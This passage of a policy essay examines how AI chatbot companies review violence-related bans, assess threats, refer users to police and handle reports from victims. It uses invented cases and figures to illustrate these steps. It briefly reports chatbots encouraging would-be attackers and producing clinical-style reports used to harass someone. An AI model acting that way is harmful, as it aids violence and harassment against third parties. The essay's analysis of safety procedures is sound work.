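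In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Users won 88% of the time when those cases are included. The 59% is the better figure because a default decision doesn't show whether the platform was right. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform, but that figure may also include default decisions.

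The 59% is not an error rate for platforms either, because people who bring disputes have strong reasons to think the platform was wrong. The centre disagreed more often when platforms left content up (63%) than when they removed it (52%). For content that users reported under the rules on violence and crime, it disagreed in 138 of 183 cases (75%). Reviewers can be too lenient as well as too harsh, although these cases involved public posts rather than private plans.

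Account suspensions are closest to what AI companies do, but there is little evidence on them. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts and saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions for which it saw the content. The share across all the disputes could be higher if platforms mostly supplied content when they expected to win.

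A similar body for chatbots would need a different procedure. When reviewing a suspended account, the centre asks for the last post that broke the rules. In one case TikTok sent a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a home, and the centre upheld the suspension. A single message would often not be enough to judge a chatbot user, but giving an outside body months of private conversations would be much more intrusive than giving it one public post.

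Users who win may still not get their accounts back, because the decisions are not binding. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of the decisions it had responded to. The process took an average of 65 days in the year to March 2026, a long time to be without an account needed for work.

### The missing figures

No AI company publishes how many users it restores after banning them for violence. Anthropic's 42,000 successful appeals might include hundreds of such users or none. The company already breaks down its child safety reports by source, with 12,614 from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier. If it also broke down bans, appeals and restorations by type of violation, readers could see whether reviewers overturn violence bans more often than spam bans. Yearly totals for broad categories seem unlikely to help people evade detection, though companies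 might worry that they would.

Companies also don't disclose how often two reviewers agree on whether to ban an account. None of the tables that Maynard describes in the EU's reporting template covers agreement between reviewers. If OpenAI reported that two reviewers working separately disagreed on a third of violence bans, outsiders would know that the outcome of an appeal depended heavily on who read it.

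The third gap is data on what users do after their accounts are restored. A company could count how many it bans again within six months, for example. That count could be too high, because a crime novelist might trigger the same false flag twice, or too low, because a dangerous user might switch to another chatbot. To confirm a repeat violation, someone would have to review the second ban without knowing about the first. A high rate of confirmed repeat violations would be the first direct evidence that a company was restoring the wrong people.

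From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study what the law calls systemic risks, such as risks to public security. A request for anonymised records of account restorations might qualify. OpenAI could object that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and that most of these bans concern private chats.

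## Judging a threat and deciding who acts on it

A reviewer mostly needs the message and the rule to decide whether a message breaks a rule. Judging whether the user is dangerous also requires predicting what a stranger will do, and much of the evidence for that is outside the conversation. The user may own a gun, or have a sister who is worried about him, and not mention either to a chatbot.

Police, schools and employers judge danger with a method called threat assessment. The National Threat Assessment Center's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a US Secret Service guide for state and local police, distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. Many attackers made no explicit threat beforehand, and many people who make threats never act on them. According to the National Institute of Justice, students did not try to carry out about 97% of the threats that staff in Virginia's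 schools assessed over four school years. A company that treats a breach of its rule against threats as proof of danger will therefore suspect many harmless people and miss some dangerous ones.

### How a threat assessment works

The National Threat Assessment Center gives the example of a family who call the police about a relative. His boss has fired him, he blames the boss for his divorce, and he says he has nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime, but a threat assessment unit can still look into the case.

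The unit first checks whether anyone's life is in immediate danger. If the man were on his way to the office with a gun, officers would go there before the unit assessed him. Otherwise the unit can begin with a preliminary inquiry. It might interview the caller and the man, talk to someone who knows him well, check his criminal record and look at his public posts. It then either closes the case or starts a full assessment, and writes down why.

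A full assessment adds longer interviews, conversations with more people from different parts of the man's life, and records from employers, schools or doctors where the law allows. The centre wants several sources because people behave differently at home and at work, and official records leave a lot out. For example, a man who harassed women for months may have a police record that shows only one charge of trespassing.

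Investigators consider 20 themes, including recent losses, past violence, access to weapons and whether the man has frightened people who know him. They also look for protective factors, such as a supportive family or a willingness to accept help. The centre advises against treating the themes as a checklist.

The response depends on what is driving him. The unit might help him find work or treatment, persuade him to leave his gun with a friend, ask a court to remove it, or arrest him if he has committed a crime. It then checks whether the plan is working and changes it if necessary. Investigators ask whether he poses a risk "at this time", so a reassuring answer may be out of date within months.

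### Warning behaviours

In *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours that suggest someone's risk of violence is rising. They describe these as recent changes in behaviour that call for a response, even if nobody yet knows who the target is.

For *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (2026), Almond, Zamany and colleagues asked 257 people who had threatened violence between 2015 and 2020 whether they had shown each warning behaviour. Of these, 133 said they had later committed or attempted a violent act.

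| Warning behaviour | What it means | Later violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or like past attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first violent act, as a test of one's ability | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
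| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intent to be violent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave only violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | 83% | 73% |

Last resort behaviour often stems from a recent crisis. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services says common triggers include the loss of a relationship or a job. Direct threats, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to detect, were the least useful for telling the two groups apart, though everyone in the study had made some kind of threat.

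These figures probably overstate how useful the behaviours are. Participants came from a website for small paid tasks, and they reported both the violence and the warning signs from memory. Someone who remembers attacking a person may also remember the preceding weeks as more ominous than they were. The study also counted both a shove and attempted murder as violence.

Even taken at face value, a warning behaviour proves little when few users are dangerous. Planning or preparation was 3.7 times as common among the participants who became violent as among the others. In the invented service, flagged accounts include 111 harmless users for every dangerous one. Finding signs of planning would reduce that ratio to about 30 to one, so the user would still have only about a 3% chance of being dangerous. The classifier may also have flagged the account because of the same questions that look like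 planning, in which case the reviewer would be counting the same evidence twice.

Several warning behaviours together are more worrying than one. Participants who became violent reported an average of 5.3 of the eight, compared with about two for the others. But a reviewer can't multiply the odds for each behaviour, because most of them tend to occur together. When Almond and colleagues allowed for this overlap, planning, energy bursts and novel aggression each still multiplied the odds of violence by about three to four.

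### How well structured tools predict violence

Psychiatrists and courts often use formal tools that list risk factors and produce a score or a rating. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of nine such tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools for violence rated 92% of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not.

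In a typical sample, 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent, and 91% of those rated low risk did not. A chatbot company would get a much lower figure than 41%, because about a third of the people in a typical sample became violent. Suppose a tool worked equally well on the 90 dangerous and 10,000 harmless flagged users in the invented service. It would rate about 83 of the dangerous users and 6,400 of the harmless ones as moderate or high risk, so only 1.3% of them would be dangerous. It would rate the other seven dangerous users and about 3,600 harmless ones as low risk.

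A low rating from such a tool would therefore be a fairly good reason to restore an account, but a high rating would be a poor reason to call the police. The reviewer in the invented example wrongly kept only 500 harmless users banned, far fewer than the tool would. Novelists may be easier to recognise than harmless psychiatric patients, but the gap suggests that the example was rather optimistic about the reviewer's accuracy.

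Later research has not found much better tools. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools used on patients leaving secure hospitals. They report the AUC, the chance that a person who became violent had scored higher than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four tools with enough good data on violence had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72. All but one of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers analysed the data.

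Stalking needs its own risk assessment tools, because a stalker can do great harm without physical violence and may persist for years. The Stalking Risk Profile uses different risk factors for different kinds of stalker. For a rejected former partner, past violence and threats are important signs of future violence, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) tested the profile on 217 Australian adults referred to a mental health service. Assessors' ratings identified most of those who reoffended but also flagged many people who did not. The ratings predicted violence and renewed stalking of the same victim better than stalking of someone new.

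Another tool is the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management. In *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*, Coupland, Storey and colleagues (2022) followed 100 stalking offenders for an average of 13 years, during which 45 were investigated, charged or convicted for stalking-related offences. Adding up the risk factors predicted who would reoffend, but according to *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking*, the assessors' overall risk ratings did not.

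This is some evidence against relying on an expert's overall impression, though 100 offenders from one clinic is a small sample. A company could have reviewers record each warning sign separately before giving an overall view, and later compare the two.

### What threat assessment has achieved in schools

The National Threat Assessment Center says threat assessment aims to find and address whatever is pushing someone towards violence, so prediction is not its only purpose. Whether people fare better when an organisation uses it is therefore a better test than predictive accuracy.

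*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a randomised trial in 40 American schools. Half the schools trained their staff in threat assessment immediately, and the other half waited a year. During that year 201 students made threats, divided almost equally between the two groups. In the trained schools, 56% of these students received counselling and 25% received a long suspension, compared with 25% and 49% in the other schools.

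The trial is good evidence that threat assessment changes how adults respond to threats. It doesn't show that the method prevents violence, because only seven students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups. Dewey Cornell is also the method's main developer, as *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) discloses. Still, trained schools suspended far fewer students without any obvious rise in violence, which is encouraging for a company that bans many harmless people.

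### What a chat log leaves out

A reviewer at a chatbot company can do only part of a preliminary inquiry, because the reviewer can't visit the user, talk to his family or check whether he has bought a gun. Fixation and planning may appear in the conversations, but a first act of violence probably won't unless the user mentions it. Protective factors, such as a brother who visits every weekend, are even easier to miss because people have little reason to mention them to a chatbot.

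But chat logs may contain evidence that a police unit would struggle to find. Someone might write to ChatGPT every night for months about a person he hates, while telling an interviewer that he has moved on. Dated messages could also show an energy burst more reliably than a relative's memory.

It is unclear how to interpret leakage in a chat. Meloy's definition requires telling a third party, and Almond and colleagues studied people who made their threats before ChatGPT existed. Telling a chatbot about a violent fantasy may be closer to writing in a diary than to telling a friend. Applying the tools to ordinary users is also a problem because researchers have mostly tested them on offenders and psychiatric patients, as *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* (2025) points out.

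A reviewer who finds no plan in the conversations should often conclude that the danger is unknown, rather than low. The company can learn a little more by asking the user to explain the worrying messages, for example during an appeal. It would usually need the police or someone who knows the user to tell it whether he owns a gun or has frightened his family.

### What the law allows and requires

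American law lets some companies tell the police about a dangerous user but does not generally require it. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, but a provider may give them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

This exception, like OpenAI's requirement that a threat be imminent, fits slow-building cases poorly. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to wait until the danger is imminent, which may leave the police too little time to act. The good-faith test does protect a company that makes an honest mistake about whether there is an emergency.

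The Act may not apply to chatbots, since OpenAI failed to show Judge Corley that it covers ChatGPT. If it doesn't apply, it wouldn't require an emergency before a company makes a referral, though the company's privacy promises and other laws may still limit what it can disclose.

European law is stricter about reporting. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and the danger need not be imminent. It applies to ChatGPT if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that ChatGPT is a hosting service. The law does not require companies to search everyone's conversations for such crimes.

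French law could therefore require a company to report a conversation that an American company would be unsure it was allowed to report. Any legislature that makes reporting compulsory has to choose between a duty limited to emergencies, which would miss cases that build slowly, and a broader duty, which would lead companies to report many harmless people to the police.

### The case against easy referral

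Most referrals for violence will probably be mistaken, as about seven in eight were in the invented service. Each mistake exposes someone's private writing to the police and may bring officers to the door of a person who was asking for help.

A mistaken referral can also leave a lasting record. The National Threat Assessment Center advises police units to keep records even of reports they judge unfounded, and to share them with other agencies where appropriate. This helps if a second report about the same person arrives later, but it could also leave a novelist who was referred by mistake with a police file she never learns about.

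A police visit to someone in a mental health crisis could end badly if officers arrive expecting an attacker. If other users then stop confiding in chatbots, companies will see fewer messages that reveal danger. Little direct evidence exists on how large these effects are.

Weak tips also waste police time. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2024 that American police were receiving more tips about online child abuse than they could properly investigate, and struggled to tell which ones might lead to a child in danger. OpenAI still makes a tiny number of violence referrals compared with its child safety reports, but that number could grow quickly if the law punished companies only for failing to report.

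The centre recommends a "low threshold of concern" for starting an assessment, which may end after a conversation and an offer of help. In its 2018 guide, as summarised by the research organisation CNA, the Secret Service expects schools to handle the vast majority of concerns themselves and advises them to set a separate threshold for involving the police. A chatbot company could likewise look closely at many accounts and refer few to the police.

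The response also depends on who receives the report. A specialist unit can begin by calling a relative, while an ordinary police station may just send a patrol car. Many communities have no organised way to handle such reports, so a company would need to find out in advance where specialist units exist.

### An escalation procedure

For each account flagged for violence, a company could have reviewers decide separately whether the user broke a rule and how dangerous the user appears. The first decision determines any ordinary penalty, and the second determines who handles the case next. The time limits below are illustrations, since no study shows which ones work best.

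| Apparent danger | What the company does | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apply the ordinary rules | Reviewer | One week |
| Unclear | Limit access and read the account's history | Threat specialist | Three days |
| Serious but not immediate | Suspend the account and consider a referral | Named senior specialist | One day |
| Immediate | Call the police, then finish the review | Specialist on duty | One hour |

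The best evidence for sorting cases by danger comes from Virginia, where school staff classify threats as transient or substantive, meaning serious. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* describes a study of 844 threats. Students attempted to carry out only 2.5% of them, but were 36 times more likely to attempt a threat that staff had called substantive. With only about 21 attempts, the exact multiple is uncertain. Two people classifying the same case agreed just 70% of the time, so a company should expect many disputes over borderline cases and send doubtful ones up a level.

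Reading an account's whole history makes sense because warning behaviours accumulate, and some, such as an energy burst, are visible only over time. Software could find the relevant passages, but the specialist should also be able to search the account directly in case the software misses something. Reading a whole history seriously intrudes on privacy, so it should be reserved for accounts where danger is clear or can't be ruled out. If a specialist spent two hours on each of the 572 users whose bans the hypothetical reviewer upheld, the work would take about eight people working for a month. It would still miss the dangerous users whom the first reviewer had cleared.

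For the most serious categories, such as mass-casualty weapons, the company should restore an account only if a second specialist agrees. This would keep more harmless users banned. It also helps less if both specialists make the same mistakes, so the second should read the account's history before seeing the first one's conclusion. No published trial has tested this in account review.

A company could also limit a user's access instead of banning the user or fully restoring the account. It might let the user write emails or study for an exam but block conversations about weapons, or about a person the user seems fixated on. This would reduce the harm to innocent users during a review. There is little evidence for limited access, however. The school trial suggests that milder responses can replace many exclusions, but a school can also watch and counsel a student, while a restricted user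 can open another chatbot.

Time limits stop a worrying case from sitting in a queue. The National Threat Assessment Center recommends setting one for each step and naming the person responsible. That advice is based on experience rather than experiments. A deadline could encourage hasty decisions, so a missed deadline should move the case to someone more senior and never restore the account automatically.

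A written reason should state which new fact justified the decision and what the company still doesn't know. Another person can check "The user is writing a thriller and sent three chapters" but not "low risk." De-Arteaga and colleagues note that having to explain a decision may also make reviewers less likely to defer to software. However, reviewers may start pasting in stock phrases, as happens with many forms.

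The named decision-maker should be a specialist outside the sales and public affairs teams. If investigators recommend a referral and this person refuses, the file should contain both arguments. If OpenAI had published such a rule before June 2025, outsiders would at least know whose job it was to decide whether to refer Van Rootselaar. A named individual may refer too many cases for fear of blame, so the company should examine unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones.

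Someone should review serious cases again after one month and after three months, and whenever the company learns something new about the user. Risk changes over time, and almost half of the stalking offenders Coupland and colleagues followed came to official attention again. The company should also reopen old cases when it relaxes its referral criteria. If it has banned a user, it would need to check for new accounts, because the old one will have no new activity.

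The procedure helps only if staff follow it. In the school trial, students in schools that followed the method more closely were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. This correlation doesn't show that following the method caused the difference, since better-run schools may be more likely both to follow it and to respond to students in these ways.

### One account from flag to re-check

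Suppose the classifier flags the account of Paul, the user who has a grudge against his former manager and asked about past attackers' weapons and office door locks. A reviewer finds that he has broken no rule, because he never asked for help hurting anyone. If the company considered only whether he broke a rule, it would close the case.

The reviewer rates the danger as unclear because Paul recently lost his job and keeps mentioning the manager by name. The company blocks conversations about weapons and building security but leaves the rest of his account open. A threat specialist then reads passages from the past eight months. Paul's complaints about the manager have gone from weekly to daily. He has also mentioned Sunday lunches with his sister, a job interview next week and a crime novel set in an office.

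The novel might explain all of Paul's questions, so the specialist asks him about it. He sends four chapters, which explain his questions about weapons but not why he asked about the car park exits at his former manager's workplace. The specialist now rates the danger as serious but not immediate, since Paul has mentioned no date and no weapon of his own. The company suspends the account. A second specialist reads the history without seeing that rating and agrees.

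The senior specialist has a day to decide whether to make a referral. If Paul lived in the EU and Article 18 applied, the company would probably have to report him. In the US, its lawyer is unsure whether this counts as an emergency, because Paul might be months from doing anything, or might never do it. The specialist decides that it is an emergency. She writes that his fixation is growing quickly, that he has asked about a real building, and that the company can't find out whether he is armed.

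She sends the relevant passages to a police threat assessment unit, along with the chapters and the facts in Paul's favour. An officer calls Paul's sister, who says he has been sleeping badly and owns a hunting rifle. Paul agrees to leave the rifle with her and to see a doctor. The company checks for new accounts after one month and after three, and reconsiders the suspension each time.

The police might instead have found a harmless man with an unpleasant hobby. The referral would still have been reasonable given what the company knew, but it would have subjected Paul to a police visit and perhaps left him with a permanent record. If his chapters had included a chase through the same car park, the two specialists could have restored his account without involving the police. They would have recorded the scene as their reason and reviewed the account again a month later.

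## Reports from victims and others outside the conversation

In Paul's case, the company went to the police before his sister told anyone about the hunting rifle. If she had written to the company, the specialist could have known about the rifle before deciding whether to refer the case. People a user has harmed or threatened can send a victim report, and they may know even more than a relative. But the main AI companies designed their reporting forms mostly for complaints about content, and someone who is afraid of a person may have no content to show.

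### What an outsider knows

Suppose Daniel sends a ten-page "psychological assessment" of his former wife, Maria, to her employer every week. Maria suspects that a chatbot wrote it, but she doesn't know which one or which email address he signed up with. She can't see whether he has also asked the chatbot where she lives now. She also wouldn't know if a classifier flagged his account last month and a reviewer restored it.

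She does have his voicemails, photographs of his car outside her flat and a court order requiring him to stay away. None of these is in his chats, where a reviewer might see only a man asking for help to describe a difficult divorce. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control, gives an example of how innocent such text can look. A woman's partner wants to see her location at all times and expects a letter apologising for her refusal. She asks a chatbot to write it, and a reader who didn't know the background would see an ordinary apology.

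*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) argues that chatbots are less likely to refuse a harmful request when it concerns an intimate partner than when it concerns a stranger. If the companies' classifiers have the same weakness, which outsiders can't check, they will miss many of the cases in which the victim knows who is responsible. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) quotes an expert who says that some chatbots, built to be supportive, have encouraged users who wanted to carry out attacks. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a dangerous conversation can stay friendly throughout.

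Maria's message may go to a support agent who mostly handles passwords and refunds. OpenAI replied to Doe from its support address. *Shortchanged* (2024), a study of financial abuse in consumer complaints, notes that little research exists on what happens when survivors of partner abuse seek help from a company through channels other than customer service.

### Where an outsider can write

The public can report rule-breaking or illegal content to OpenAI through a web form, *Report Content*. The form asks for an explanation, links where available and, if possible, the specific law that the content breaks. The company promises a receipt and keeps the report confidential, but warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. People can also report a ChatGPT conversation shared by link, and they don't need to sign in to do so (OpenAI, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in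 a shared link?*).

Maria could describe Daniel's behaviour in the form's additional information field, but she has no link to give. It is also unclear how a report about a person reaches the staff who assess violence. OpenAI lists outside reports among its ways of finding violations, but its April 2026 statement on violence describes automated detection at length and does not mention them.

Anthropic's reporting routes are narrower. According to its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, members of the public can report content that another user shares publicly or that they receive from Claude. Anthropic describes its user safety inbox as a place to report "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses". The assessment came from Daniel rather than Claude, so neither description fits it well, though staff might still read an email about it.

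Google has a complaint process that comes closer to what Maria needs, but it covers only images and videos of a person that another user made with the Gemini app without that person's consent. The victim uploads the file, and software checks whether Google's AI created it. She doesn't have to know who made it or where it appeared, and if Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict that user's account. However, she must be an adult with a personal Google account, give her full legal name and pass a face check by camera. Google confirms receipt but gives no updates. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, people have to sign in to report other problems with Gemini, and a legal report starts from a menu below the chatbot's response, which Maria has never seen.

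### Whether companies act on reports

No published test seems to show how an AI company handles a report about a dangerous user. The closest is a small test of OpenAI's European reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In September 2025, its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about suicide and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst responses. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered one report within two weeks and did not say which one.

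The researchers were complaining about what the chatbot said, and a report about a violent former partner might get more attention. OpenAI may also have acted on some reports without replying. Without a reply, though, someone like Maria would still not know whether to write again, go to court or move house.

Social media offers better evidence. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude pictures of five fictional women and checked that they resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times on X from ten new accounts, then reported all 50 posts while posing as the women. Half the reports claimed copyright infringement, which American law requires platforms to act on promptly, and the other half cited X's rule against nudity without consent.

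X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within about 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks it removed none of the other 25, and it did not penalize or notify the five accounts that had posted those.

X seems to have handled copyright reports about the same woman together, so the 25 removals may reflect only five decisions. Even then, the result would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If X had removed five of the ten batches at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five copyright batches.

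Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that Li Qiwei, the study's lead author, concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". Legal pressure is probably the main reason the copyright reports worked better than the privacy reports, but the copyright reports were also longer and more formal, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one. X also allows consensual nudity, so somebody has to judge whether the woman in a privacy report agreed. The study covered only one platform, and the posts averaged about eight views each.

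A copyright complaint is a poor tool for someone hiding from a stalker, because X passes the full name, email address and street address of the person complaining to whoever posted the picture. The photographer also usually owns the copyright, so a victim can't honestly file a complaint over a picture her former partner took.

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 American adults whose intimate images others had made or shared without consent. Their most common complaint was that platforms answered too late or not at all. One participant, reporting an impersonator who had stolen erotic photographs, could not select impersonation, harassment and sexual content in the same report. The participant and a group of friends filed reports every day, and Instagram then disabled the impersonator's account for three days.

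Steps victims took to protect themselves sometimes left them unable to report abuse. A teenager deleted abusive messages on Discord and then could not report them. On Reddit, blocking and unblocking the man who was threatening her stopped her from filing a report. When she reported a man on Discord for offering to pay her for sexual images, moderators banned her for "unsafe activity". She later left details out of a report to Reddit because she feared another ban.

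A sample of thirteen people is too small to show how often platforms fail, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk. For three of the thirteen, reporting was over within a day. But some of the problems come from the design of the forms and would affect anyone who used them. Platforms were also much more responsive once lawyers got involved, as OpenAI was in Doe's case.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, according to Constantin. It would be more useful if it included the number of outside reports about violence and the share that led to action.

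### What the law covers

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report specific items they consider illegal. The reporter normally explains the problem, gives the item's exact location, such as a web address, and provides a name and email address. The company must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell the reporter what it decided.

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in finding illegal content. A helpline for abused women could apply to become one. But the rule covers only online platforms, and private ChatGPT conversations may not count as part of an online platform.

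OpenAI stores Daniel's conversations, so if ChatGPT is at least a hosting service, Maria could file an ordinary notice. But she can't give the location of a chat she has never seen. Her report might have more effect under Article 18, the duty to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety. If she enclosed a recorded death threat, OpenAI might have to pass it on even if it never found the chat.

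Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, and Hindi gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that the request forms varied a lot and were not always easy to find. Bluesky did not appear to let people without a profile there report deepfake nudes.

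The Take It Down Act works best when the chatbot's output is public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) is about one such case, the sexualised pictures that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has made of people on X. The Act does not require an AI company to act against a user who makes such a picture in a private chat and sends it by email, and it doesn't apply to text.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers more kinds of harm. Services must let users and "affected persons", including non-users in the UK who are the subject of the content, report illegal content and complain. But as Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act mainly covers search results and content that one user can encounter from another, and Daniel's conversation with a chatbot is neither. OpenAI has a form for complaints that it has breached the Act, but offers it only to "UK users".

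None of these laws clearly entitles Maria to have an AI company examine Daniel's account. The police can investigate him, and a court can order the company to act, as Judge Kahn did in Doe's case. Both usually take longer than a report to the company, and a lawsuit costs far more.

### A channel for reports about people

An AI company could still build a channel for such reports without waiting for a new law. Its reporting page should be open to people without an account and should first ask whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, the page should tell the person reporting to call the emergency services, and it should alert the specialist on duty, who has an hour to act under the procedure set out earlier.

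If nobody is in immediate danger, Maria uses the form to report what Daniel has done, and she can select several kinds of harm. She enters every email address, phone number and username she knows for him, uploads the assessments and voicemails, and gives a safe way to contact her. She can add more later. A relative, lawyer or helpline can also fill in the form for her. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, tells victims in *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online* to save evidence before doing anything else, and the company could repeat that advice at the top of the page.

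Staff then look for Daniel's account. His email address may identify it, but his name alone is not enough, because many users are called Daniel. If he signed up with another address, staff can search the chatbot's past output for a few distinctive sentences from the assessment. An exact match on a long passage would be strong evidence, and the search would expose little of anyone else's writing. The search will fail if he rewrote the text, deleted the chat long ago or used another company's chatbot. In that case the company should tell Maria it could not link her report to an account, so that she can try elsewhere.

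Once staff find a probable match, they save a copy of the account's records before contacting Daniel, who might otherwise delete them. Few people should have access to the copy, and the company should erase it after a fixed period if the report leads to no action.

Next, staff check whether a classifier has ever flagged the account and whether a reviewer has restored it. The invented service shows how much this check could help. Suppose people report 30% of its 100 dangerous users and one in 10,000 of its harmless ones. The company receives about 1,030 reports, of which only 30 concern dangerous users. A classifier had also flagged 27 of those 30, but only about one of the reported harmless users. A report about a flagged account is therefore right about 27 times in 28, compared with about three times in 1,000 for an account with no flag.

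These figures assume that false reports and false flags are unrelated, but they can share a cause. For example, a harmless man in a bitter divorce might write angry messages to a chatbot and also be falsely reported by his former wife. If false reports were 20 times as common among wrongly flagged users, about 20 harmless users would have both a flag and a report. More than half of all users with both would still be dangerous.

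The link would be particularly useful for finding mistaken restorations. If people reported 30% of dangerous users, about five of the 18 whom the reviewer restored would have a report against them. The company could find those five by rechecking at most about 25 accounts, far fewer than if it chose accounts at random. But 30% is a guess, and probably too high, because many victims don't know that they are in danger or that the attacker uses a chatbot. At 3%, the recheck would usually find one dangerous user or none.

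Someone trained in stalking and threat assessment should read the report alongside the relevant chats. A support agent shouldn't decide the case, and neither should a reviewer who checks only whether Daniel's messages break a rule. The reader needs both the report and the chats because each changes the meaning of the other. A question about a gym's opening hours seems harmless until Maria mentions that she goes there every Tuesday. If each of the 1,030 reports took an hour, the work would take seven or eight people a month.

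The company then replies to Maria. It should tell her whether it found an account, whether it found a violation and whether it acted, without describing the chats. It should give her a case number so that a second report reaches the same reviewer. If Daniel later appeals a ban, the company should not restore his account until it has asked Maria whether anything has happened since.

### False reports, privacy and retaliation

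Daniel could use the same channel to report Maria. He might attach the ten-page assessment, which a chatbot has made look professional, as ChatGPT did with the clinical-style reports on Doe. The reader should give no weight to length or polish and look for checkable facts, such as a court order number or the original recording of a voicemail. When two people report each other, the same reader should handle both cases.

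A report should lead to a review, and only rarely to a penalty by itself. In the invented service, banning every unflagged user whom someone reported would ban 999 harmless people and three dangerous ones. A threat in Daniel's own voice is stronger evidence than a report alone, because the company can hear it.

Companies already have rules against abuse of their reporting systems. OpenAI may act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices". Anthropic may, after a warning, stop processing reports from people who often file such notices. These rules probably deter repeat offenders more than a stalker who needs only one convincing report. They could also frighten genuine victims, as the Discord ban frightened the teenager. A company should penalise people only for reports it can show to be deliberately false. No AI company publishes how many false reports it receives.

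The privacy objection is serious, because the channel would let a reviewer read someone's private conversations based on a stranger's report. Searching for exact passages first reduces the intrusion, since most weak reports would be dropped at that stage. The reviewer could then open only the conversations about Maria, and read the whole account only if those suggested danger.

Replying to reports can also reveal who has an account. *Same violence, different answer* notes that survivors take their situations to chatbots too, so Daniel might report Maria to find out whether she has an account. The company should therefore send everyone the same neutral receipt, and disclose an outcome only to reporters who have confirmed their identity and supplied credible evidence of harm. Google's face check is one way to confirm identity, but some frightened people will refuse it, so a helpline or lawyer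 should be able to vouch for them. A reply confirming that the company acted would still tell Maria that Daniel has an account there, but that seems a small loss of privacy for someone who has probably threatened her.

Acting on the report may put Maria in danger. OpenAI says it will notify the "content owner" of any action it takes, and in the EU, a company with a duty to give reasons may have to tell the user that its decision followed a notice. The company normally doesn't have to name the sender, but Daniel will probably guess if he loses his account two days after Maria writes. People interviewed by Qiwei and colleagues had similar fears. One was very careful with his phone while reporting a picture, because a wrong tap could have alerted the man threatening him.

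Before it does anything Daniel would notice, the company should therefore ask Maria whether she is safe and whether she needs a few days to warn her family or speak to a helpline. It should also check that he can't read her email. Her answer should affect the timing, but she shouldn't have a veto, because Daniel may be a danger to others too. If his chats show that he is looking for her new address, waiting could be more dangerous than provoking him.
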